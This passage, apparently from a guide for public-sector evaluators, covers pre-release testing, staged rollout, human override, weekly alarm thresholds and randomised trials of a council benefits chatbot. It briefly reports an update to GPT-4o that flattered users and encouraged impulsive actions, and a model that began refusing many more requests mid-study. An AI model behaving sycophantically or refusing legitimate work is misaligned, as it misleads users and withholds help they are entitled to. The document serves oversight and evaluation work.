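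An independent tester has no launch date to meet and hasn't grown used to the system's faults. Outsiders can also ask questions that the team has stopped asking. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) suggests asking an organisation's leaders who monitors the system and what would cause them to shut it down. A council that can't say what would cause it to shut down its chatbot isn't ready to release it.

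Outsiders usually know less about the system, though. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the operator often has the most complete logs and usage figures, but also an interest in the result. An outside tester who sees only examples the supplier chose adds little, so the council's contract should let the tester choose the questions, read the logs and send an unedited report to the official who signs.

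### Signs of pressure in the record

Pressure to release a system usually shows indirectly, since few officials would write that they released it because the minister had already announced it. The pass mark may have dropped after the results came in, an inconclusive result may have become a pass, or the team may have reclassified a failure as out of scope. The launch announcement may also be older than the test report. The record should include the explanation for any of these, which can be innocent.

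A record with no objections can also be a warning sign. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the trial users had responded well.

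OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday the model was clearly not working as it should. A firm that depends on pleasing its users has a reason to believe good ratings over a tester's unease, though OpenAI doesn't mention commercial pressure and the decision to release may have been an honest mistake. The company has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence is qualitative. The council could decide before testing what it will do if the scores are good but its most experienced adviser still dislikes the answers.

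### Checking that people can take back control

The UK testing framework calls for an operational acceptance test before release. The test checks that the organisation can run the system safely from day to day. For AI, this includes checking whether staff can override the system, stop it and reverse its decisions.

To test manual override, the council can give advisers some wrong answers and see whether they can correct the answers before residents act on them. The framework suggests recording the override rate, the share of AI decisions that staff change. A high rate may mean that the system is poor or that staff don't trust it. A low rate is harder to interpret because it can result from either good answers or inattentive staff. To tell which, the council can occasionally plant a known error in the advisers' queue, with a safeguard to stop it from reaching a resident.

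The framework measures the emergency stop by the average time from starting a shutdown to fully disabling the system. The council should also time this outside office hours and check what residents see afterwards. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, but the full return to the older model took around 24 hours. A team therefore needs to time both its quickest fix and its full fix.

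If the council finds that one version of a fraud system wrongly stopped payments, it needs records of which version handled each case so that it can find the people affected and pay them. It can't withdraw a chatbot's advice in the same way, especially if residents used the chatbot anonymously. It may have to publish a correction and accept late claims from people who were wrongly told they didn't qualify.

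The fallback also needs people who can still do the work. The UK testing framework warns that staff may lose the skills they need to check an AI system or take over from it. If the advisers haven't calculated a benefit by hand for two years, using the emergency stop may leave residents without a reliable service.

### Four stages of release

In the first stage, the system runs alongside the current process, unseen by residents. The chatbot could draft replies to residents' emails while advisers answer them as usual, and the council could then compare the two. This shows how the system handles real inputs, including attachments, spelling mistakes and three questions in one message, without exposing anyone to its errors. It can't show how residents would respond to a draft that asks for their income, for example, because the drafts are never sent. CDDO's model has no separate stage for this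 kind of test, but the test suits any service in which staff already handle the same cases.

In a small internal trial, advisers use the chatbot at their desks, so the council can also learn whether they check, ignore or copy its answers, and whether checking takes longer than writing a reply themselves. But advisers know the rules and can spot many errors that a resident would miss.

In a pilot, real users depend on the system, so the council finds out what residents do with a confusing answer, who gives up and whether more people ring the phone line to check the chatbot's answers. Amsterdam's pilot exposed a bias against women and Dutch nationals that its earlier tests had missed. However, staff may give a pilot more attention than they will give the permanent service, and the pilot districts may not be typical.

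Full release brings the remaining users, the busiest days, determined attackers and rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 500 unseen drafts and a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a pilot of 5,000 conversations. In a year with 100,000 conversations, it will happen about 20 times.

The full release can itself be gradual. For new versions of high-risk systems, CDDO recommends moving from 5 per cent of use to 25 and then 100, with a way to stop at any point. The first step catches only serious faults. If the chatbot has 2,000 conversations a week, that step covers 100 of them. If the council raises an alarm at six failures in those 100, a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 5 per cent would trigger it only 38 per cent of the time. The council should therefore stay at 5 per cent of use for several weeks or move up cautiously.

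Departments use different names for these stages. CDDO uses "pilot" for an early test of whether an idea is worth pursuing, often with a prototype, and two "beta" phases follow it. HM Treasury uses the word for a larger trial after small-scale testing. A minister who hears that "the pilot succeeded" should therefore ask how many members of the public used the system.

### What happens to each test after release

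A sensible division for the council's chatbot would be:

| Check before release | After release | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks and pass marks | Stops | Reopens if the chatbot gets a new use or a new group of users |
| Running unseen beside the current process | Stops | Returns for a new model |
| Fixed test set | Rerun after every change | Also run on a schedule, in case of unannounced changes |
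| Past red-team failures and perturbation tests | Rerun after every change | New red teaming for new features |
| Comparing the LLM judge with people | Rerun after changes to the chatbot or the judge | Uses fresh answers |
| Override, emergency stop and reversal | Rerun after changes to connected software | Staff also practise them regularly |
| Human marking of answers | Continuous | A random sample every week |
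| Error rates by group | Continuous | Combines several months of samples |
| User feedback, response times and costs | Continuous | Adds complaints and incidents once the service is live |

When the team reruns the fixed test set as a regression test, it should treat some cases, such as urgent questions about eviction, as critical. The team should not release a new version that fails a critical case, even if the version's total score has risen.

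A regression test can't detect a change in what residents ask. Suppose the chatbot answers 70 per cent of eviction questions correctly and 95 per cent of all others. If eviction questions rise from 2 to 6 per cent of enquiries, overall accuracy drops from 94.5 to 93.5 per cent. The regression test would give the same score as before, because neither its questions nor the chatbot has changed.

This is one form of drift, and teams can look for it without marking any answers. The council could compare the mix of topics each month with the mix at launch. A simple measure is half the sum of the changes in each topic's share, with rises and falls both counted as positive. If eviction rose four points, parking permits fell four and nothing else changed, the measure would be four points. A change in the mix doesn't prove that the answers are worse, since January may always bring more questions about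 rent, so someone still has to read the answers on the topics that changed.

### An alarm rule for the weekly sample

Suppose the council's advisers review 200 randomly chosen answers each week and normally find serious faults in 2 per cent of them. They expect four such answers a week, but chance alone will often produce two or six. The council needs to choose how many should trigger an investigation.

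If *p* is the true failure rate, the chance of an alarm at *k* or more failures is

P(alarm) = 1 − the sum, for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, of C(200, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ,

where C(200, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers from 200. The table gives the results for three possible alarms.

| Alarm at | False alarms if the rate is still 2% | Weeks with an alarm if the rate rises to 3% | Weeks with an alarm if the rate rises to 5% |
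|---|---|---|---|
| 7 failures | 11% of weeks | 39% | 88% |
| 9 failures | 2% of weeks | 15% | 67% |
| 11 failures | 0.3% of weeks | 4% | 42% |

An alarm threshold of nine gives about one false alarm a year. It has about a two-in-three chance of catching a rise to 5 per cent in any given week, and an 89 per cent chance of catching it within two weeks. A threshold of seven catches the rise sooner but gives almost six false alarms a year.

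As with sepsis alerts, too many false alarms may lead staff to ignore the real ones. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists this "alert fatigue" among the field's main challenges. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per cent in one week out of 50 and 2 per cent in the others. About four alarms in ten would be real if the alarm were set at nine failures, compared with about one in seven if it were set at seven.

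The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed rise in failures would do and what an investigation involves. Seven may be reasonable if a false alarm means that an adviser spends an hour rereading answers, but the council would want stronger evidence before switching off the chatbot. It could also set two thresholds, investigating after seven failures and restricting the service after 11.

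The council could catch more real problems without more false alarms by reviewing more answers. With 400 answers a week and an alarm at 15, false alarms occur in under 2 per cent of weeks, and a rise to 5 per cent sets off the alarm about 90 per cent of the time. At three minutes an answer, though, this would take 20 hours of advisers' time a week instead of ten.

Adding up failures over several weeks helps to detect small, lasting rises. If the failure rate goes up to 3 per cent, the weekly alarm set at nine failures has a 48 per cent chance of sounding at least once in four weeks. An alarm set at 25 failures over four weeks has nearly the same chance, about 45 per cent, but its chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent instead of 8. The four-week alarm reacts slowly to a sudden fault, so the council could use both.

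None of these rules should apply to the most serious failures. One dangerous reply about self-harm calls for immediate action, even if the other 199 answers were perfect. Before attributing an alarm to the chatbot, the council should check that the markers haven't become stricter by slipping a few answers with agreed marks into the weekly sample.

### Setting the baseline

The alarm also depends on an accurate estimate of the normal failure rate. If the council found four failures in its first 200 answers, the true rate could be between 0.8 and 5 per cent. If it is really 3 per cent, the alarm set at nine failures will sound in 15 per cent of weeks when nothing new has gone wrong. Four weeks of data with the same failure rate would narrow the range to between 1.2 and 3.2 per cent.

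*Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026) proposes a separate step at go-live, called activation. In its example, a department uses AI to send letters to the right team. The department spends the first weeks recording what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately the system routes them and whether some groups wait longer. It then sets alert thresholds, and the project team formally hands the service over to the staff who will run it. The proposal draws on about six discussions with practitioners and a comparison of four official frameworks. Nobody has yet tested whether it improves results.

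The step is useful, but a system that is bad from its first day will look normal if the team measures it only against its own early performance. The council should compare the baseline with the pass mark, and treat a large gap as a failed release.

### Groups, overrides and complaints

The weekly sample provides little information about small groups. If one user in ten is not fluent in English, only about 20 of the 200 answers will be theirs. Their failure rate could rise from 2 to 12 per cent and raise the overall rate only to 3 per cent, which would usually be too low to trigger the alarm at nine failures. The council can combine three months of samples, which would give about 260 answers for this group, or review extra conversations from the group and report those results separately.

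This work falls to the organisation using the system. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that such organisations are uniquely placed to find unfairness because they are close to the users and the setting. A model supplier can't see whether the council's chatbot sends migrants to the wrong form more often than it does other residents.

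Override rates and complaints take less work to collect than marked answers but, like users' ratings, they miss errors that nobody notices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at NIST workshops said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The council should look for a fault when complaints cluster, but it should never take a lack of complaints as proof that the system has no faults.

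The UK testing framework recommends recording the number of incidents, the response to each one, and the time taken to detect and fix it. The detection time is especially informative. If residents received the wrong income threshold for five weeks before anyone noticed, the council should find out why its weekly reviews missed the error and add the case to its regression tests. CDDO also wants senior officials to hear about the most serious incidents within 24 hours.

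### When the supplier changes the model

The council rents its model from a supplier, which will replace the model from time to time. Even a better model can make the chatbot worse, because the council wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose its filters' cut-offs for the old model.

To protect itself against model changes, the council should first ask for a contract that provides a fixed version of the model, notice of changes, and a period when the old and new versions are both available. When a new version arrives, the team runs its regression, bias and safety tests on both and compares the results question by question. It checks its LLM judge against fresh human marks, runs the new version on real enquiries without showing users its answers, and then releases it gradually. It records the date of each change and tells any impact evaluators, since a new version can complicate a trial.

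When a supplier makes a change, CDDO sets a "presumption to pause" the service until the organisation has tested it again. This gives suppliers a reason to warn their customers, but pausing also makes things harder for residents who can't get through by phone. CDDO seems to recognise this, because its detailed table is more lenient than its rule. In the lowest tier, somebody need only notify the service's owner, while in the highest the service must halt until the senior responsible owner signs off the new tests. For the council's chatbot, a fair compromise would be to pause high-stakes topics such as eviction and review more answers on everything else.

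Suppliers can't give notice of some changes because they don't know about them either. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell the first complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after complaints became more frequent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers and put odd characters or broken code into some outputs. Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the bugs right away.

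A second decline in 2026 came from the software around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes three faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that prompted complaints over two months. In one case, Anthropic meant to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

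The model's name would not have revealed the fault to a customer in either case. The council therefore needs to run its regression tests on a schedule as well as after announced changes. The UK testing framework gives quarterly tests as an example, but these would be too infrequent here. A small automated set could run every day at little cost. It may still miss intermittent faults, because a bug that affects one request in 100 has only a 63 per cent chance of affecting at least one of 100 daily test questions.

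### How well organisations monitor their systems

Nobody has good figures on how many organisations do all this, or how many faults they catch. The best recent evidence comes from reviews of published methods and from practitioners' accounts of their difficulties.

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in a live service. Much of the material on generative AI came from companies selling monitoring tools. One of them, Superwise, says it has monitored more than 10 billion model runs. That figure suggests the tool is widely used, but it doesn't measure how well the tool finds faults.

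The methods also cover only parts of a system. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers, from the data coming in to the effect on the organisation's work, and no source covered all five. Most focused on the model and its outputs. If the council monitors only the chatbot's answers, it could miss a broken link to the application form. Detection and alerts are largely automatic, but people do most of the work of choosing thresholds and finding causes, so a council that buys a monitoring tool still needs staff to run it.

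Rao and colleagues reached a similar view after analysing 87 papers and contributions from more than 250 participants at three workshops in 2025. Practitioners lacked trusted standards, clear baselines and reliable correct answers to compare live outputs with. They also had no agreed schedule for monitoring, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others described monitoring as expensive and said that competition encouraged companies to move fast. The report shows which problems experts consider important, but it wasn't designed to measure how common they are.

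One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance given so many compliance failures. Lin and colleagues raise another problem that would remain even if every company were honest. Organisations collect compliance records to show regulators what happened, and these records often can't show whether one system is better than another.

Their example is self-driving cars. California has required companies to report each time a test car dropped out of self-driving mode, and how far the cars drove. A company that tests on busy city streets may report more of these events than one that uses quiet roads, even if its cars are safer. A federal system collects crash reports but not the distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes. A study of Waymo's driverless cars was more informative because it compared crashes over 7.14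 million miles with estimates for human drivers. The result still depended on how well the comparison matched the roads and conditions, and the researchers needed Waymo's own mileage data.

The same error is easy to make with a chatbot. Suppose the council logs 40 complaints in January and 60 in February. If conversations doubled from 20,000 to 40,000, the rate fell from 2 complaints per 1,000 conversations to 1.5. But the rate might have fallen only because February's users asked easier questions or couldn't find the complaints page.

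In their position paper, Lin and colleagues accept that operational records are valuable for detecting incidents and fixing faults. Their argument is strongest against comparisons between organisations, which may define a complaint or an incident differently. The council's weekly sample avoids some of these problems, because the council knows how many answers it reviewed and chose them at random. To compare its failure rate with another council's, it would also need the same marking criteria and a similar mix of questions.

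## What impact evaluators take from the test results

Suppose the council commissions a randomised trial to find out whether its chatbot leads more eligible people to claim help with rent. For three months, the council's website will offer the chatbot to a random half of the residents who log in to ask about this help, and will show the other half the old web page. The testers already know how often the chatbot is wrong, on which topics and for whom, and these findings affect almost every choice in the trial's design.

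The evaluators therefore need the test results before they settle that design. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation*, a guide for police forces, tells evaluators to obtain the results of any previous evaluation and to keep monitoring the risks that early testing identified. It also suggests an independent evaluator for higher-risk tools that have had little testing, or only internal testing.

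### What testers should hand over

| Item | What it should contain | What the evaluators use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | The model, instructions, documents, filters and cut-offs in use, with dates | Defining what the trial tests and noticing changes during it |
| Test set | The questions, reference answers and marking criteria, and how the team chose them | Judging how closely the tests resemble the cases in the trial |
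| Scores with uncertainty | Each score with its interval and number of questions | Checking assumptions, and estimating the likely effect and the sample size |
| Known failures | Errors from tests and red teaming, with their severity | Listing risks, choosing harm outcomes and setting stopping rules |
| Results by group | Error rates for each group, including groups too small to judge | Naming subgroups before the trial starts |
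| Untested uses | Topics, languages and kinds of user that no test covered | Deciding whom to leave out or watch more closely |

The list of untested uses is the easiest to forget, because test reports describe the tests that took place. If the council tested its chatbot only in English, the evaluators could see no reported problems in Somali and wrongly conclude that it works well in that language. Knowing about the gap, they could exclude Somali conversations from the trial, or include them and have someone read every one.

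Each known failure should come with a note on how the testers found it, because red-team findings show what kind of harm to look for but not how often it will occur.

### Assumptions, harms and stopping rules

In the council's theory of change, a resident asks a question, gets a correct answer, believes it, applies and receives the money. Output tests provide evidence on whether the answer is correct, but very little on the other steps. HM Treasury's AI guidance makes a similar division for a hypothetical website chatbot, which might help users by giving more accurate information, saving them effort or imitating human conversation. The evaluators expect evidence on accuracy from the testing phase and on effort from existing research, but may have to collect their own evidence on the value of imitating human conversation. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, since a survey question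 about accuracy would add little to a good test.

The evaluators should still limit the assumption to what the test showed. For example, instead of "The chatbot gives accurate advice", they could write "The chatbot answers 90 to 95 per cent of everyday questions correctly when residents mention all the relevant facts", which they can check during the trial.

HM Treasury also recommends "pre-mortem" sessions, in which participants imagine that the intervention has failed and suggest why. Testers are useful in these sessions because they can add faults found in testing. If an adviser predicts that residents will abandon the form, for example, a tester might add that the chatbot often misreads questions from self-employed people.

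For each serious failure on the testers' list, the evaluators should choose a related outcome that they can measure in both groups. If the chatbot sometimes tells eligible people that they don't qualify, the evaluators could count the eligible residents in each group who have not claimed after three months. They need both counts because the old web page misleads people too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring harm with the same instruments in both groups and reporting every harm, whether or not the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Nobody has yet shown that following these guidelines improves studies, though most of the guidelines adapt long-standing practice in medicine and economics.

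A test team's marking scale can help evaluators define harm. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a five-point scale for rating feedback from an early AI assistant at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. The lowest score was for "actively harmful" feedback, such as encouraging unnecessary tests.

The guidelines also call for numerical stopping rules, set before the trial, that trigger a review, a pause or an end to data collection. Test results help evaluators set realistic thresholds for these rules. If 2 per cent of answers normally contain a serious fault, a rule that pauses the trial at 1 per cent will probably pause it in the first week. The council might review the trial if its weekly sample triggers the usual alarm, and withdraw the chatbot from eviction questions after a single confirmed case of dangerous advice.

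Stopping a trial as soon as the results look good is riskier, for the same reason that adding test questions until a system passes is risky. Evaluators should plan any early checks for benefits in advance and require stronger evidence at each one.

### How a test score affects the size of the trial

The council might also want a separate trial for self-employed residents, whose claims are harder. In this example, 70 per cent of them currently act on correct advice about what to claim. The chatbot gives correct advice on 80 per cent of 400 test questions on the topic. An evaluator would be hasty to plan for an effect of ten percentage points.

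But suppose only half of the residents follow the chatbot's advice, and the others do what they would have done anyway. Then the share who act on correct advice will be

(0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 70) = 75 per cent,

and the expected effect is five points. For a trial that compares two percentages, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

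The 7.85 comes from two common choices, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists (the trial's power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if it doesn't.

| What happens in the trial | Control group | Chatbot group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the advice | 70% | 80% | 290 |
| Half follow it | 70% | 75% | 1,250 |
| Half follow it, and a fifth of the control group get equally good advice from another chatbot | 72% | 75% | 3,400 |
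| A quarter follow it | 70% | 72.5% | 5,100 |

If an evaluator recruited 290 people per group and then found that half ignored the advice, the trial would have only about a 27 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It would probably show no significant difference, and the council might scrap a useful service.

Because the difference is squared in the formula, detecting an effect half as large requires about four times as many people. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives the general rule that the sample must grow with the inverse square of the difference in take-up between the groups. If half of the treatment group and none of the control group take part, the trial needs four times the sample it would need with full take-up. If only 10 per cent of the treatment group take part, it needs 100 times the sample. The rule doesn't always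 hold strictly. For instance, the loss of power will be smaller if the people who follow the advice are mainly those who would otherwise have gone wrong.

Take-up matters even more if the council can't withhold the chatbot from anyone. HM Treasury suggests offering it to everybody and randomising encouragement to use it, such as a letter. If the letter raises use from 10 to 30 per cent, that 20-point difference means the trial needs about 25 times as many people as one with perfect take-up.

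Uncertainty in the test score also makes the expected effect and the required sample size uncertain. With 400 questions, a score of 80 per cent has an interval from about 76 to 84. If half of the residents follow the advice, the expected effect could be anywhere from three to seven percentage points. The trial could need 3,550 people per group for the smallest effect in that range, or 620 for the largest. Adding a few hundred test questions may cost less than recruiting 2,000 people the trial turns out not to need.

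None of these calculations accounts for subgroups. Suppose a tenth of the people in the trial of 1,250 per arm are not fluent in English, and the testers found more errors in answers to people like them. With about 125 of them in each arm, the trial could reliably detect an effect among them only if it was about 16 points or larger. HM Treasury suggests recruiting extra people from small groups and then reweighting the overall result. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes roughly four times the sample needed for the overall effect. This applies when there are two groups of equal size and the difference is as large as the overall effect. Each half of the sample gives an estimate with twice the variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. The council would need 5,000 people per arm to detect such a difference. It could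 test for differences involving one or two groups at most, and the bias tests are the best guide to which groups to choose.

The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level, 0.5 per cent instead of 5, for new claims about the effects of AI. That would raise the 1,250 to about 2,120. The stricter level makes sense for a study that may influence national policy, but a council making a reversible decision about its own website could reasonably keep to 5 per cent.

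Whatever the sample, the main analysis should compare everyone offered the chatbot with everyone not offered it. People who follow its advice may be more organised than those who don't, so comparing followers with the control group could overstate the chatbot's effect. The evaluators can estimate the effect on followers afterwards by dividing the overall effect by the share who followed the advice. Here, dividing five points by 0.5 gives ten points, which matches the difference that the testers' score implied. The division is valid only if the chatbot had no effect on anyone who ignored its advice.

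### The grant-fraud trial and the missing false alarms

HM Treasury's AI guidance includes a hypothetical trial that shows what can go wrong without test results. People apply for grants to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions and send photographs as evidence. An AI system flags suspicious patterns and photographs that seem to show the same thing twice, and grant officers decide whether to reject the application. The evaluators randomly assign officers to work with or without the system, and each group assesses about 20,000 applications.

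Officers with the system reject 10 per cent of applications, compared with 5 per cent for officers without it. The evaluators can't observe whether each rejection was right, so they use appeals as an indirect measure. Rejected applicants appeal at the same rate in both groups, and their appeals succeed at the same rate. HM Treasury infers that the extra rejections "did not come at the cost of rejecting more legitimate applications".

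That doesn't follow, because the guidance defines the rate of successful appeals as a share of rejections, and the number of rejections doubled. Suppose 4 per cent of rejected applicants win an appeal in each group:

| | With the AI system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejections | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 80 | 40 |
| Successful appeals as a share of all applications | 0.4% | 0.2% |

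An honest applicant was therefore about twice as likely to be wrongly rejected and have to win an appeal. On these figures, the system increased the proportion of applications that officers wrongly rejected, which was one of the effects the trial was testing for.

HM Treasury acknowledges in a footnote that some wrongly rejected people won't appeal, so the appeals may understate the number of wrongful rejections. If only one in four wrongly rejected people appeals and wins, there were 320 wrongful rejections with the system and 160 without it. Correct rejections would also have doubled, from 840 to 1,680. A department might decide that stopping 840 more ineligible claims justifies 160 more wrongful rejections, but it should know both figures when it decides.

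The evaluators would have known from the precision of the flags in testing that many of the extra rejections might be wrong. Suppose that 80 per cent of flags were correct in tests, and that all 1,000 extra rejections came from flagged applications. If the officers accepted every flag, about 200 of those rejections were wrong, although only 40 extra appeals succeeded. If the officers checked carefully, they would have cleared many of the false flags, and the system's log should show those clearances. For all 1,000 rejections to be right, the system must have raised at least 1,250 flags, and the officers must have cleared the 250 false ones. If the log shows that they cleared only ten, at least about 190 of the extra rejections were wrong.

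This calculation works only if the flags are as precise in real use as they were in testing. Precision depends on how common ineligible applications are, so the evaluators also need to know what share of the test set was ineligible. Suppose the system flags 80 per cent of ineligible applications and 2 per cent of legitimate ones. If half of the applications in the test set are ineligible, 98 per cent of its flags will be correct. If only a tenth of real applications are ineligible, that figure drops to 82 per cent, even though the system has not changed.

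The more direct method is to have other staff recheck a sample of decisions. HM Treasury mentions this in the same footnote but warns that it takes time. Reviewers could reassess 300 rejections from each group without knowing which group each case came from. If they found that 16 per cent of the rejections in the group with the AI system were wrong, the estimate for that group would be between about 250 and 410 wrongful rejections. This seems a modest amount of work for a system that can deny people money.

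The 20,000 applications per group also provide less evidence than 20,000 independent ones would, because the trial assigned officers to groups, not individual applications, and each officer has habits. If each group had 40 officers with 500 applications each, even a correlation of 0.01 between decisions by the same officer would give a design effect of about 6, so the 20,000 applications would provide as much evidence as about 3,340 independent ones. The rise in rejections would still be far too large to explain by chance, but chance might explain the doubling of successful appeals. HM Treasury suggests randomising by day or by application if officers are scarce, though it warns that officers who switch back and forth may get confused.

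### Following false statements into the finished document

In another of HM Treasury's invented trials, civil servants use a language model to summarise documents for ministers' briefing notes. Those with the tool spend an average of 3 hours 15 minutes on each note, and those without it 4 hours 55 minutes. Supervisors and independent experts mark a random selection of notes for accuracy and quality. The experts aren't told who used the tool, though the supervisors may know. Notes written with the tool average 80 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for those written without it, and HM Treasury concludes that the tool saved 100 minutes per note without reducing quality.

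A gap of one point is reassuring only if the estimate is precise. If the experts marked 50 notes from each group and the marks had a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of almost six points to a rise of almost four. The evaluators should decide before the trial how large a fall would matter, then check whether the interval excludes a fall of that size.

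An average mark can also hide a single invented statistic in an otherwise excellent note. HM Treasury's evaluators therefore propose to check a random sample of the tool's outputs for false information and see whether any of it reached the finished notes. The guidance gives no result for this check, so the figures here are invented.

For the check, the developers must save each summary with its version number and a link to the note it was for. The evaluators draw 200 summaries at random. A specialist splits each one into separate claims and compares them with the source documents, as a tester would. For every false claim, the specialist then looks in the finished note to see whether the writer removed it, corrected it or kept it, perhaps in different words.

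| Result for each summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No false statement | 170 | 85% |
| False statement that the writer removed or corrected | 24 | 12% |
| False statement that reached the finished note | 6 | 3% |

Writers caught the problem in 24 of the 30 faulty summaries. If testers had found false statements in only 5 per cent of summaries before release, the 15 per cent found here would suggest that real documents are harder than the ones in the test set. If the testers had also found 15 per cent, the tool would be performing as expected, and the department could concentrate on helping writers to catch the errors they miss.

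The evaluators also need to check the control group's notes, because people misread documents even without AI. To compare the groups fairly, they need to count all the false statements in each group's finished notes, including those the writers introduced themselves. They need to check for omissions separately, since a writer can't add a missing objection without knowing that it exists. The specialist could list the points each note should cover and count how many it includes.

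If someone reading outputs during a trial finds a false statement in a note that is about to reach a minister, they should correct it. But the trial then measures the tool plus an extra checker, so the evaluators should record each correction. Screening outputs before users see them causes the same problem. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists in a Home Office pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews removed the 9 per cent of summaries they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so caseworkers never had to deal with those errors.

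Time saved isn't yet a benefit to the public either. The College of Policing advises forces to track what staff do with the hours AI frees up, for example by asking them to record their activities. If civil servants spend the 100 minutes on a better second draft, the benefit will appear in the quality of their notes. But multiplying 100 minutes by the number of notes written each year will exaggerate the gain if staff spend that time waiting for the next request.

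### When the system changes during the trial

A trial can easily outlast the model version it was designed to test. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running trials of how access to language models affects people's performance. One specialist, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had started to refuse many more requests although its name hadn't changed.

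Paskov and colleagues explain that how much changing the AI system during an evaluation damages the results depends on who receives the change. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, they are no longer all receiving the same treatment, and the comparison with the control group may become unreliable. If everyone switches on the same day, the comparison can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a service that changed during the study rather than the effect of any one version.

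The simplest protection is to freeze the system. Everyone in the treatment group then uses the same version, the pre-release test results continue to apply, and the whole sample contributes to one estimate. But a supplier may not offer a fixed version for long enough, and the council can't leave a dangerous fault unfixed to keep the data consistent. The frozen version may also be obsolete by the time the results come out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) points out that a study can be sound for the version it tested but become less and less informative about the version in use.

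An alternative is to allow updates and tag every conversation with its version. The evaluators can then compare the chatbot group with the control group separately for each period. They shouldn't compare residents before and after the update, because the time of year and the rules may have changed as well. Allowing updates keeps the service up to date but splits the sample. If an update arrives halfway through the trial of 1,250 people per group, each version is tested on 625 per group, and the chance of detecting a five-point effect in either half falls from 80 per cent to about 51. Testing whether the new version works better than the old one would again take about four times the original sample.

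The evaluators therefore need to decide in advance how similar two versions must be for their results to be combined. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* separates the technology, which changes quickly, from teaching features (such as feedback on mistakes) and broader teaching aims, which last longer. For the council, a new model that still asks for the resident's income before answering might count as the same intervention, while one that also fills in the form would not. The evaluators could also use regression tests, combining the results if the new version scores within two points of the old one on the fixed test set and passes every critical case, and reporting them separately otherwise. Similar scores don't guarantee similar effects, though, because residents may trust one version more for its tone.

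*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a trial design called BRIDGE that makes more direct use of the overlap between versions. It applies when an updated model's predecessor has already been through a trial. Researchers sort new participants by whether the two models agree about them, and reuse data from the earlier trial. If both models would label a patient high-risk, the earlier trial already contains evidence about what happens to such patients, so the new trial can concentrate on patients whom only the updated model would flag. The design suits systems that give a simple label, provided that patients and treatments haven't changed much since the earlier trial. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot, which rarely gives the same answer twice.

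The remaining option is to treat evaluation as a continuing process, as in IDinsight's cycle of full trials and A/B tests. If a full trial found a gain of five points and later A/B tests found gains of one point and two, the team might estimate a total of eight. IDinsight warns that adding effects relies on strong assumptions, which become less likely to hold over time. A team that adopts only the winners of its A/B tests will also tend to overestimate their gains, because some won by luck. The Center for Global Development recommends keeping a hold-out group, a random set of people who continue without the product, so that evaluators can check the total directly. The council would find it hard to justify withholding the chatbot from this group for long if it clearly helped people to pay their rent.

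IDinsight would run a new full trial when the users, the product or the alternatives to it have changed substantially. Evaluators can easily overlook a change in the alternatives. For example, the council's chatbot could improve every month and still have a smaller effect than it had in the first trial, because more residents now get good advice from other AI systems.

Freezing is the best choice for the council's three-month trial, provided that dangerous faults are still fixed and every fix is recorded with its date. Tagging suits a study of a year or more, such as one that follows school results. The continuing approach requires many users, regular releases, and a measure that responds quickly and has been shown to correlate with the final outcome.

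### Explaining a null result

A trial that finds no clear effect can mean several different things, and the test results help to distinguish them. This is how the council's evaluators might interpret their records:

| What the records show | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy was 93 per cent in tests but 75 per cent in the trial | Residents asked harder or vaguer questions than the testers did | Improve the chatbot and the test set |
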